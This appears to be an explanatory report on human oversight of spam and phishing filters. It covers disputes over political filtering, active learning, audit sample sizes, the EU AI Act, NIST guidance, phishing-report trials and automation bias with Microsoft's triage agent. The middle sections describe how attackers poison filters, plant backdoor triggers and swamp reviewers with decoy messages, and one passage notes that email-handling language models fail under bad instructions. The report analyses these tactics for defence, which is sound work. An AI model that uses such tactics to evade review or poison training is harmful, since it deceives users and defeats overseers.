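Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers online crime, offered another explanation. Anti-spam companies run spamtraps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. An Estonian company, Koli-Lõks, reported that WinRed's emails reached its spamtraps far more often than emails from ActBlue, the Democratic platform. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, said his data showed the same.

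Spamtrap hits are better evidence about sending practices than users' complaints would be, because they don't depend on recipients' political preferences. They suggest that campaigns using WinRed had bought or collected addresses without permission. However, the article does not compare how many messages the two platforms sent, and a larger sender would hit more traps even if its lists were compiled just as carefully. The data also come from 2025, so they can't explain the results from 2020.

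Inbox.GOP, a Republican project, tracked more than 12,000 emails over 90 days and reported that 64% of Democratic and 46% of Republican emails reached inboxes, according to Townhall, a conservative site. This count, too, measured only where messages landed.

### New evidence and a new programme in 2026

Blaze Media's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (October 2026) described a study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama. The researchers estimated that Republicans lost $117 million in fundraising during two periods in 2025 when Gmail diverted campaign mail to spam. First-time donations fell during those periods. Delivery to inboxes returned to normal after Google stopped using the SURBL blocklist in September 2025.

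Donations are better evidence of whether recipients wanted the mail than the share of it sent to spam. If people who would have given money did not see the appeals, the filter was hiding mail that at least some recipients wanted. But Google disputes the method, and the study does not establish that political bias caused the filtering. The timing is also hard to interpret, because Google stopped using the list within weeks of Ferguson's letter and may have changed other things too.

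Dijkxhoorn's account and the estimate of lost donations could both be right. Blocklists flag web addresses, and many campaigns share WinRed's. If some of them mailed spamtraps, listing that address could also hide messages from campaigns that wrote only to willing supporters. The unequal errors would then have come from an outside list, and checking only users' reports would have missed the cause.

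Google has also tried treating political senders separately. Its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* describes a pilot, run from September 2022 to January 2023, in which campaigns had to meet eligibility and authentication requirements. Mailgun, a company that delivers bulk email, said more than 100 political committees took part and described the idea as letting the recipient decide instead of the algorithm.

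The programme was due to return on 8 September 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, and Campbell (2026), in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*, presented it as a way around the filter. Cocito (2026), writing for the campaign-software company NGP VAN in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, said that it gives Gmail clearer signals about a verified campaign's mail but neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. Mailgun found detailed requirements in Google's documentation but no clear technical explanation of what the programme does to a message.

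If Cocito is right, verification could reduce errors caused by poor authentication, but complaints would still count against a campaign. If verified mail instead bypassed the filter, the two parties' false positive rates would both fall to zero, and recipients would have to deal with the unwanted mail themselves.

### Other groups of senders and recipients

The 2020 study also gave its accounts different ages and genders, and names common among five ethnic groups, and found that none of these affected how the filters treated the mail. But a name was the only sign of an account's ethnicity, and all the accounts subscribed to the same US campaigns, so the test could not show whether filters make more errors on the mail that some communities receive.

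Language is one such difference, as Google's early trouble with Japanese showed, but none of the studies of campaign mail compared languages or countries.

To check whether a filter treats languages differently, an auditor could send the same newsletter in several languages, from the same servers, to accounts subscribed to every version. Any difference in the share sent to spam would then come from the text, since the sender and subscriptions would be the same. This test would miss the effect of real users' reports, which may differ between countries. To study that, a provider would need to compare its own records of messages that users moved out of spam, with enough mail in each language to measure a small error rate.

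The software company EveryAction estimated that 24% of nonprofits' fundraising emails went to spam in 2017, at an average cost of $30,000 per organisation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018). The estimate does not include a rate for shops or newspapers, so it cannot show that filters treated charities worse than other senders.

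## Proposals and rules for continuous human review

Outsiders could not settle whether Gmail treated Republican mail unfairly, because only Google could compare its filter's decisions with what recipients wanted. Security practitioners, researchers and lawmakers have proposed that people inside companies keep checking automated systems for both attacks and bias.

Some of the pressure for human review comes from how quickly companies have adopted AI. IT Brew reported that 55% of organisations in a survey by the security company Mimecast used AI to detect threats in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. Tom Gould, the consultant who recommended sending highly suspicious mail to reviewers, told IT Brew that "AI shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether something is safe". Conversational fraud is another reason for human review, because detecting it relies heavily on behavioural cues and human-assisted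 analysis after delivery, according to Help Net Security's account of Cofense's research. European lawmakers have made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, but not for spam filters.

### Four jobs

The proposals cover at least four jobs, which call for different skills and fail in different ways.

| Job | What the reviewer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training data | Whether the label is right and the filter should learn from the message | Poison can carry a correct label |
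| Judging uncertain messages | Whether a message is spam, phishing or ham | Reviewers never see messages that the filter misjudges with confidence |
| Approving new versions | Whether a retrained filter may replace the old one | The golden set may contain no mail like the harmed sender's |
| Auditing verdicts | How often the filter errs, and whether it errs more for some groups | Rare errors take very large samples to measure |

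A company can do one of these jobs well and neglect the rest. An analyst who judges 300 uncertain messages a day will stop some phishing but learn nothing about a charity whose newsletters the filter confidently blocks. An audit could reveal the blocked newsletters, perhaps months later, but would not stop today's phishing.

### Choosing which messages to label

Reviewers can read only a tiny part of the mail, so a program has to choose it for them. Engineers often use active learning, in which the filter's own scores determine which messages people label next. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, works like this:

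1. The provider trains the filter on the messages that people have labelled so far.
2. The filter gives every message in a large unlabelled pool a score s between 0 (certainly ham) and 1 (certainly spam).
3. A program ranks the messages by how close their scores are to 0.5.
4. Reviewers label those at the top of the list, for example the 1,000 closest.
5. The provider adds these messages to the training data, retrains the filter and repeats the process with new mail.

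Having reviewers label borderline messages saves labour because the filter learns more from them. Many filters adjust their weights after each labelled message in proportion to y − s, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and s is the filter's score for the message. A spam message that already scored 0.99 changes the weights by only 0.01 units, so the reviewer's time is almost wasted. A message that scored 0.52 changes them by 0.48 units if it is spam and 0.52 if it is ham.

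A legitimate message that scored 0.99 would change the filter's weights the most, by 0.99 units. Uncertainty sampling never selects it, because the score doesn't indicate that the filter is wrong.

An attacker can avoid human review by making the filter confident that a message is ham. A phishing message with enough hidden text to score 0.05 never reaches a reviewer, and neither does a message containing a backdoor's trigger if the poisoned filter confidently classifies it as ham.

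The attacker can also overload the reviewers. Suppose the filter classifies 5,000 messages a day as uncertain, 200 of them from a new phishing campaign. If reviewers label 1,000 of the 5,000 at random, they will label about 40 from the campaign. If the attacker adds 45,000 harmless but borderline messages a day, the reviewers will label only about four from the campaign and spend about 90% of their time on the decoys.

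Active learning can even help an attacker poison the filter. If the attacker writes focused-attack messages, like those in the SpamBayes experiment, so that they score near 0.5, reviewers will see them before ordinary mail and correctly label them as spam, and the provider will train the filter on them.

A provider can make these attacks harder by labelling only one message from each group of near-copies and by limiting how many it selects from any one sender. It should also reserve some of the reviewers' time for messages chosen at random, which can reveal mistakes the filter made with confidence and are needed to measure its accuracy. The filter does little better than chance on borderline messages, so its error rate on them is almost useless for estimating its error rate on the rest of the mail. An auditor can correct for uneven selection by weighting each message by 1/π, where π is the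 probability that the program would select it. Under pure uncertainty sampling, π is zero for messages the filter classifies confidently, so no weighting can make up for their absence.

Reviewing uncertain cases catches some attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 pages, about 2%, that attackers had altered to deceive the detector. The attackers used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The count excludes any altered page that the detector accepted with high confidence.

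### How many messages people must check

Suppose a share p of the training mail is poison, and reviewers check n messages chosen at random. The probability that they draw at least one poisoned message is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance that a random sample of n messages includes at least one poisoned message, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p, where p is the share of mail that is poisoned. If 1% of the mail is poisoned, the share that disabled SpamBayes, 300 checks are enough. At 0.06%, the largest share per target in Yang and colleagues' attack on malware detectors, reviewers need about 5,000 checks.

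Both numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned message. A reviewer who recognises only a share r of them needs about 3/(p·r) checks:

| Share of poison the reviewer recognises | Checks if 1% of the mail is poison | Checks if 0.06% is poison |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 5,000 |
| Half | 600 | 10,000 |
| 14% | 2,100 | 35,700 |
| None | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The 14% comes from a study of images, cited by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the training images that attackers had subtly altered without changing the labels. People reviewing mail might do better or worse. The last row applies when reviewers check only whether labels are correct and the attacker uses correctly labelled poisoned examples.

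Auditing for false positives takes similar numbers. To show with 95% confidence that a filter blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate mail, reviewers must check about 3,000 legitimate messages and find none blocked. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 messages to support the same claim. Showing this separately for ten language groups takes about 30,000 messages without an error. At a minute each, that is 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks for one full-time reviewer. The result holds only until the filter or the mail changes.

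Even a good filter would often fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 messages. If the true rate were 0.01% in all ten languages, the chance that all ten samples were error-free would be 5%. A provider would therefore need larger samples that allow for a few errors.

A modest audit could find serious bias in a filter, even though it could not show that the filter is nearly free of bias. If a filter blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in one language, a sample of 30 legitimate messages in that language would very probably include a blocked one.

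The sample also has to represent all legitimate mail, including what landed in spam folders. Most of this mail belongs to people who have not agreed to let a stranger read it. If a provider samples only volunteers' mail, the error rate it measures may not apply to other users.

### Using a few verified examples to clean the rest

Random checks might find one or two poisoned messages and leave hundreds in the training data. Han and colleagues designed their method, SAGE, to find the rest by comparing every training example with a few that an expert has verified. It targets poison with correct labels. The researchers tested it on pictures:

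1. They trained a neural network on a separate picture collection to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists.
2. They assumed that an expert had verified 22 pictures from the poisoned training set: two clean ones from each of ten categories, and two poisoned ones.
3. For every other training picture i, the program calculated a poison score.
4. It removed every picture with a score of 0.5 or more and trained the final classifier on what was left.

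The poison score is a weighted average over the verified pictures j:

score(i) = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here g(j) is 1 if verified picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim(i, j) measures how similar the two pictures' lists of numbers are. The value τ sets how strongly the most similar pictures dominate the average. A picture that closely resembles a verified poison and none of the clean pictures gets a score near 1.

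The main test used the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, with 500 of them poisoned. Each attack aimed to make the trained classifier mislabel one chosen picture. Without a defence, the two stronger attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. After SAGE had cleaned the data, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in every setting. It discarded 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. In one setting, a defence that used no verified examples matched SAGE's 5%, but it had to discard about 20,000 pictures to do so.

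Other results were weaker. Against backdoor attacks, SAGE cut the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, depending on the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 image categories, it found only half of the poisoned pictures, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on email, and they noted that data other than images would need a separate evaluation. They assumed that the expert's verdicts were correct and did not measure the effect of mistakes. They also did not test an attacker who makes the poisoned examples differ from one another, which they identified as a threat to the method's central assumption.

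The idea could plausibly work against some attacks on mail filters. The messages in a dictionary attack closely resemble each other, so one verified example might be enough to find the rest. Focused attack messages would be harder to catch because they share names and phrases with the competitor's real letters. The verified clean examples would have to include such letters, or the program might discard the real letters too.

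In the picture tests, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures when the researchers chose the clean examples at random, compared with about 500 at most when they took equal numbers from each category. If a mail filter's verified messages were all in English, the program might similarly discard legitimate mail in other languages.

Somebody must also find the first two poisoned examples. If 1% of the examples were poisoned, a reviewer who recognised every poisoned example would need to check about 470 at random to have a 95% chance of finding two, and a reviewer who recognised 14% of them would need to check about 3,400.

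### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan.

Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

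Other articles cover the rest of a reviewer's work. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a reprint of the Act's text, includes the rules on testing before release (Article 9) and on labelling and cleaning data and checking it for bias (Article 10). Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased output feeds back into its training. Mail filters trained on their own classifications face that risk. Articles 9, 10 and 15 set out what providers must achieve but do not require a person to do each check.

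None of these requirements applies to an ordinary spam filter. The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of "minimal or no risk", a category for which it says the Act introduces no rules, and the Council of the EU classes them the same way. A phishing filter at a power company would not become high-risk merely because the company runs critical infrastructure, since components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act therefore treats an employer's program for sorting applications as high-risk, but not the filter that might hide an application before the program receives it.

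An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also gave providers of high-risk systems more time. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Two parts of the amendment do affect filters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces a duty on all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI with a milder duty to support such understanding, so the Commission's statement that minimal-risk systems face no new rules is not quite complete. The regulation also lets providers of any AI system process sensitive personal data to detect and correct certain harmful biases, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. EU law treats political opinions, religion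 and ethnic origin as sensitive data, so the change could help a mail provider check whether its filter blocks more of one group's mail, though it does not require such a check.

### What NIST says about defences

NIST's classification has no legal force either. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary and deliberately leaves organisations to decide what risks to accept. The classification is mainly useful to a filter's owner for its account of which defences work against which attacks.

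Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning that damages a whole filter can usually be detected because standard accuracy measures fall sharply. They call attacks on a few chosen targets "notoriously challenging to defend against". They also cite a proof that any defence is limited when an attacker poisons the results for one subgroup. Cleaning the data works better when poison makes up a large share of it. This pattern fits the earlier experiments, in which the dictionary attack was easy to notice but the attacks on one company's mail passed standard tests.

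The defences in the classification are mostly automatic. Besides cleaning the data, a provider can control who may change it, record where each example came from, or train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their votes. If someone discovers a wrong verdict after release, poison forensics can trace it to the training examples that caused it. Reviewers could then use an auditor's discovery to decide which training data to check.

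The classification also lists real attacks, including one on VirusTotal in which somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to make classifiers misjudge it. It also counts the attempts to skew Gmail's filter as poisoning attacks, although Google has not said whether they worked. In each case the system kept learning from new data.

Vassilev and colleagues describe the design of defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because researchers lack provably secure learning methods for many tasks. They also warn that a system trained to resist attacks may become less accurate and less fair, so a provider may have to decide how to balance security, accuracy and fairness. Human reviewers can tell the provider how much a particular defence harms each group of senders, but the provider would still have to make that choice.

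One recommendation is that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. A provider could test human review the same way, by having other staff try to get poisoned messages past the reviewers.

### The case against oversight duties

Some critics doubt that oversight rules improve decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, but the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argued that the policies let vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

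The same could happen with mail. Suppose a company gives an analyst 480 uncertain messages to judge in an eight-hour day, or one a minute, and the analyst releases a phishing message that costs a customer $50,000. The company can call this human error, although it chose the filter and the workload. The oversight rule would have shifted the blame to the analyst without improving the decision.

In a Financial Times article summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that the people who oversee Gmail's spam protection work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review, and that people may be bad at judging decisions to ban accounts. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) describes a circular practice in which organisations install algorithms to make up for human weaknesses,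 then ask humans to correct the algorithms.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the AI Act already addresses part of this criticism, because it places the duties on the provider and deployer, not on the individual reviewer, and requires that people be able to override the system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that the Act addresses automation bias but notes that people do not always judge AI decisions well. Article 14 is weak on this point, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

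The Act, too, combines oversight with other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14, under which oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after providers have met those other requirements, such as the ones on data and robustness. Green's objection is strongest against a company that uses a reviewer in place of those measures.

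His evidence also covers only one kind of oversight, in which a person checks a government algorithm's decisions. Judging uncertain mail under time pressure is similar. Checking a sample of training data or approving a new version of a filter is less so, because the reviewers can take longer, consult each other and repeat the check. Showing whether they do these tasks well would take separate evidence.

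Green proposes institutional oversight rather than simply removing people. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public must then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the algorithm. Public review has no obvious equivalent at a private mail company, but the evidence requirement could easily apply there too.

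A provider could meet this requirement by mixing known poisoned, phishing and legitimate messages into its reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones. If reviewers caught only 50 of 100 planted poisoned messages, the provider would know that finding poison that makes up 0.06% of its training data takes about 10,000 random checks, instead of the 5,000 needed if reviewers caught every poisoned message. It could then decide whether to pay for the extra checks, train the reviewers or spend the money on another defence. It would have to keep replacing the planted messages, since attackers change their methods and reviewers would learn to recognise old examples.

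## Trials of people as reviewers of suspicious mail

Providers have published little about how often their own reviewers are wrong. Researchers know more about employees who report suspicious mail at work and the security analysts who check those reports.

### Employees as phishing detectors

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) analysed a 15-month experiment at a company that worked in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The experiment began in July 2019 with 14,733 of the company's more than 56,000 employees. The company sent each participant eight simulated phishing emails at random times. It also gave the participants and another 6,300 employees a button in their mail program for reporting suspicious messages. A separate anti-phishing program re-examined every reported message with stricter settings than the company's ordinary filter, and IT staff could overrule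 its verdicts.

Participants reported about 9% of the simulated emails and clicked on 5.7%. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22%, while employees who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, reported fewer than 8%. About 71% of participants never reported anything.

Reports came quickly, with about 10% arriving within five minutes of the email's delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that a campaign that reached 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, with a high probability of one within five minutes. That is optimistic if there are only eight reports. If each report has an independent 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of getting at least one in that time is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight. With eight reports, the chance of getting at least one within half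 an hour is about 94%.

The researchers put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. These figures seem to include reports of the simulated emails, which were correct by design. Of the 7,191 reports the company received about other mail, 49% were about harmless messages, 33% were about spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% were about phishing and other threats.

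The anti-phishing program decided more than 90% of those 7,191 cases. IT staff decided the other 689, about 1.5 a day, and overturned the program's verdict in 50 of them. Staff had little work because the company accepted the program's verdicts on about 6,500 messages without staff review. Lain and colleagues also used the program's verdicts, corrected only where staff had intervened, to measure the employees' accuracy, so any remaining mistakes affect those figures too.

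The researchers used reports from the last five months to identify 252 large phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. They calculated that the company could have detected these campaigns soon after they began. Such reports can include emails that are never seen by people who review the messages a filter is unsure about.

Reporting did not decline over the 15 months, and employees who always learned the result of their reports went on to report more. But 90% of those who reported anything reported six messages or fewer, so few people reported enough to get tired of it. Lain and colleagues recommended using staff reports in addition to other defences. They were unsure whether the results would apply to small organisations or software companies.

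People find legitimate mail that the filter has blocked only if they check their spam folders, so a button for reporting suspicious mail doesn't help with it. In Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), 52% of more than 1,000 people polled said they checked regularly, and 12% said they never did. They were visitors to a computer security website, who are probably more careful than most users.

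### Whether training makes people better at it

The company in Lain's study also showed half the participants a training page whenever they fell for a simulated email. Among these participants, 801 clicked on two or more simulated emails, compared with 647 of those who got no training. In a later questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Reading the page was voluntary, and the researchers did not test compulsory training.

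Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about phishing training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, using ten simulated campaigns over eight months. They found that annual courses and training given after a mistake were of limited value. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed about 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

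Compulsory training may work better, but Tóth's study is weaker evidence because everyone had to take the training, which left no untrained comparison group. The 31 simulated emails also differed greatly in difficulty. A fake notification from the project-management tool Jira deceived 36% of recipients, while a fake DHL delivery notice deceived nobody. The failure rate could therefore have changed because the companies sent different emails, even if the employees had not changed.

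Other training might do better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 paper on simulated phishing, reports that in a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff, mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching people rules did.

### Phishing written by language models

Employees have traditionally learned to look for bad grammar and spelling, which language models rarely produce. Chen and colleagues found in their review that phishing text from language models often combines more methods of persuasion than phishing written by people. People recognised messages based on scarcity, such as an offer about to expire, more easily than others, but were much less accurate when a message also appealed to authority. In one study in the review, personalised phishing written with a language model took 96% less time to produce and more than doubled the number of people who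 engaged with it.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study in which researchers sent phishing emails written by a language model to about 9,000 staff. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as likely as others to fall for these, even after training. This does not show that such emails are harder to recognise than those written by people, which would require comparing the two.

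Laboratory studies can make that comparison more easily. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated emails written by a language model and another rated real phishing emails, and both also rated harmless ones. The harmless emails help show whether people can recognise phishing or suspect everything. However, people who know they are rating emails may be more alert than employees dealing with a full inbox.

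A professional reviewer who also checks an email's headers and links has an advantage over the recipients in these studies.

### Honest mistakes in labels

Reviewers' mistakes also enter the filter's training data. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report that people gave wrong answers 3% to 7% of the time when researchers asked them to classify messages. Some of these answers came from SpamOrHam, a website where volunteers sorted the messages in the 2005 TREC collection. The site showed each message both as a picture of how it looked in Outlook and as its full source, according to Virus Bulletin (2006), which would have helped volunteers notice hidden text. Even so, 6.7% of their labels differed from the organisers' much more careful ones.

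In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) trained filters on incorrect labels, including the volunteers' honest mistakes. Filters that were nearly perfect with accurate labels got much worse, and some became unusable. Methods designed to tolerate mistakes helped but did not restore the original accuracy. Honest mistakes seemed to do more damage than the same number of random ones.

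A year later, Cormack and Kołcz disputed that last finding. They argued that the earlier study had underrated its best filter because it measured accuracy against labels that also contained errors. They trained 17 filters on the volunteers' labels for 80,476 messages and measured their error rates against three sets of labels. The table shows the results for two versions of one filter, a support vector machine.

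| Labels used to measure errors | Version that fits its training labels closely | Version that tolerates wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| A second set from the volunteers | 9.71% | 6.76% |
| The organisers' careful labels | 5.99% | 1.82% |
| Labels made by combining all the filters' verdicts | 5.37% | 0.85% |

The tolerant version was probably more accurate than the individual volunteers who had labelled its training mail, because their random mistakes largely cancelled out. If volunteers wrongly mark 60 of 1,000 similar spam messages as ham, the filter still learns from the other 940 labels that such messages are spam. The less tolerant version is trained to fit the 60 mistakes too. A larger λ in the training formula given earlier makes a filter more tolerant.

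The 0.85% figure may be too low, because mistakes shared by the filters would also appear in the combined labels. The result does not apply to coordinated fake "not spam" votes.

Incorrect labels are a bigger problem for testing than for training. If 6% of the test labels were incorrect, a filter that is wrong on 0.5% of messages would appear to be wrong on 5.5% to 6.5%, and one that is wrong on 1% would appear to be wrong on 5% to 7%, so the test might rank the worse filter first. A provider can train on many cheap labels if its filter tolerates mistakes, but it needs several careful people to check each message in a golden set.

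Some disagreements about whether a message is spam have no correct answer. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) studied messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another could want. The best way to find them was to look for campaigns that recipients had labelled differently. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concluded that even an ideal filter would do badly on such mail unless it accounted for each user's preferences. A human reviewer who gives a newsletter one label for everybody has the same difficulty.

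### The analysts' workload

In a large organisation, reports of suspicious mail go to a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are harmless in most organisations. In a random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees, experts found 82 (88%) to be harmless.

The sample comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study that also timed analysts. Analysts without AI took 57 minutes on average to judge 25 emails, spending about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email and 1.9 on each malicious one. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but only minutes are plausible.) At that speed, 1,000 reports a week would take about 39 hours, including 35 hours on harmless mail.

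*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) links large numbers of unreliable alerts with little context to fatigue and worse decisions. Companies have therefore tried using AI to sort the alerts first. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an assistant called CyberAlly that cut the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. Analysts checked its phishing verdicts at first and let it act more independently once they trusted it.

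### Automation bias

That trust can lead to automation bias, in which people act on a machine's false alarm or overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. People usually do better when they defer to a machine that is more accurate than they are. The bias is a problem when they stop checking in cases where their own judgement would have been better.

Bono's trial measured both kinds of error. Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts and randomly divided them into three groups. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, a program based on a language model. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen, but did not know AI was involved.

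The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted two false verdicts among each analyst's 25 emails. One phishing email was marked "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Verdict attached to the email | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
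| Malicious, wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 54% | 83% |

Of the analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict, 46% missed the phishing email, compared with 17% of those who worked alone. Bono concluded that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and the six-point differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the trial was too small to rule out a difference of 20 points.

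The analysts without AI were not very accurate either, and they marked 35% of the harmless emails as malicious. The scoring may have encouraged this, since analysts earned four points for correctly judging a malicious email and only one for a harmless email. They were also judging screenshots and files from a company where they did not work, and 44 of the 167 had less than a year's experience.

Smaller studies found similar behaviour. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 34 people without security expertise to judge six emails each, three with help from the language model Llama 2. The help reduced false positives, but people tended to accept confident answers whether or not they were correct. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of network intrusion alerts, unsure analysts did better when they took an AI assistant's suggestions, though in a few cases a suggestion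 led them to a worse decision.

### When a model reads the reports first

Microsoft introduced the Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and later made it generally available. When an employee reports an email, the agent classifies it, closes the report if it judges the email harmless, and otherwise passes it to analysts. According to Cloud Wars, a trade publication, it typically does this within 15 minutes. Administrators can restrict what it does, and analysts can read its explanations.

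In Microsoft's trial, analysts who read only the emails flagged by the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. The advantage fell to 3.1 times when Bono assumed that 20% of reports were malicious and that the agent had 80% precision and recall, which he said was close to Microsoft's internal measurements. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails that the agent had classified as harmless.

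The following table uses the trial's results to compare three ways of handling 1,000 reports. It assumes that 120 of the reports are phishing and that the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, so the agent misses 24 of the 120.

| How the reports are handled | Emails analysts read | Phishing missed | Harmless emails marked malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 1,000 | 21 | 311 |
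| Analysts read everything and see the agent's verdicts | 1,000 | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts read only what the agent flags | 120 | 36 | 13 |

The third method saves most of the analysts' time and nearly eliminates false alarms, but misses about 15 more phishing emails than analysts working alone. The analysts' recall averaged 79% without the agent and 70% with it, and the gap shrank to four points after Bono adjusted for experience. He wrote that the productivity gains did not seem to reduce protection, because the difference in recall was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can't show that the true difference is zero.

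Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and no independent trial of the agent seems to have been published. Evidence about other systems is mixed. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, warn that language models working alone often mistake legitimate mail for phishing. They propose giving the model examples of the recipient's past legitimate mail and reputation data for links and domains. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language models handling email could fail more than 97% of the time when researchers deliberately gave them bad instructions, while people failed roughly 9% to 20% of the time in phishing simulations. The 97% is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how a well-configured agent would perform. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*,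 concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions on critical security work.

When the agent closes a report, it overrules the one person who found the email suspicious, and normally nobody else looks at the email. If hidden text misled both the filter and the agent, an employee's correct report would have no effect. The remaining human review mainly corrects false alarms, which also limits what the agent learns. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can adjust its verdicts using feedback that analysts provide and approve. Analysts who read only flagged emails can tell it about harmless mail it wrongly flagged, but will rarely come across phishing it missed.

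A company could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of closed reports. In the example above, the agent closes 880 reports, of which 24 are phishing. If analysts recognised every phishing email, a sample of about 110 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the error rates in Bono's trial, they would need about 200 reports if they could see the agent's verdicts, but only about 130 if they couldn't. Analysts who couldn't see the verdicts would also wrongly flag about 45 harmless emails in their sample, so a more experienced colleague would have to recheck the flagged emails before anyone corrected the agent.
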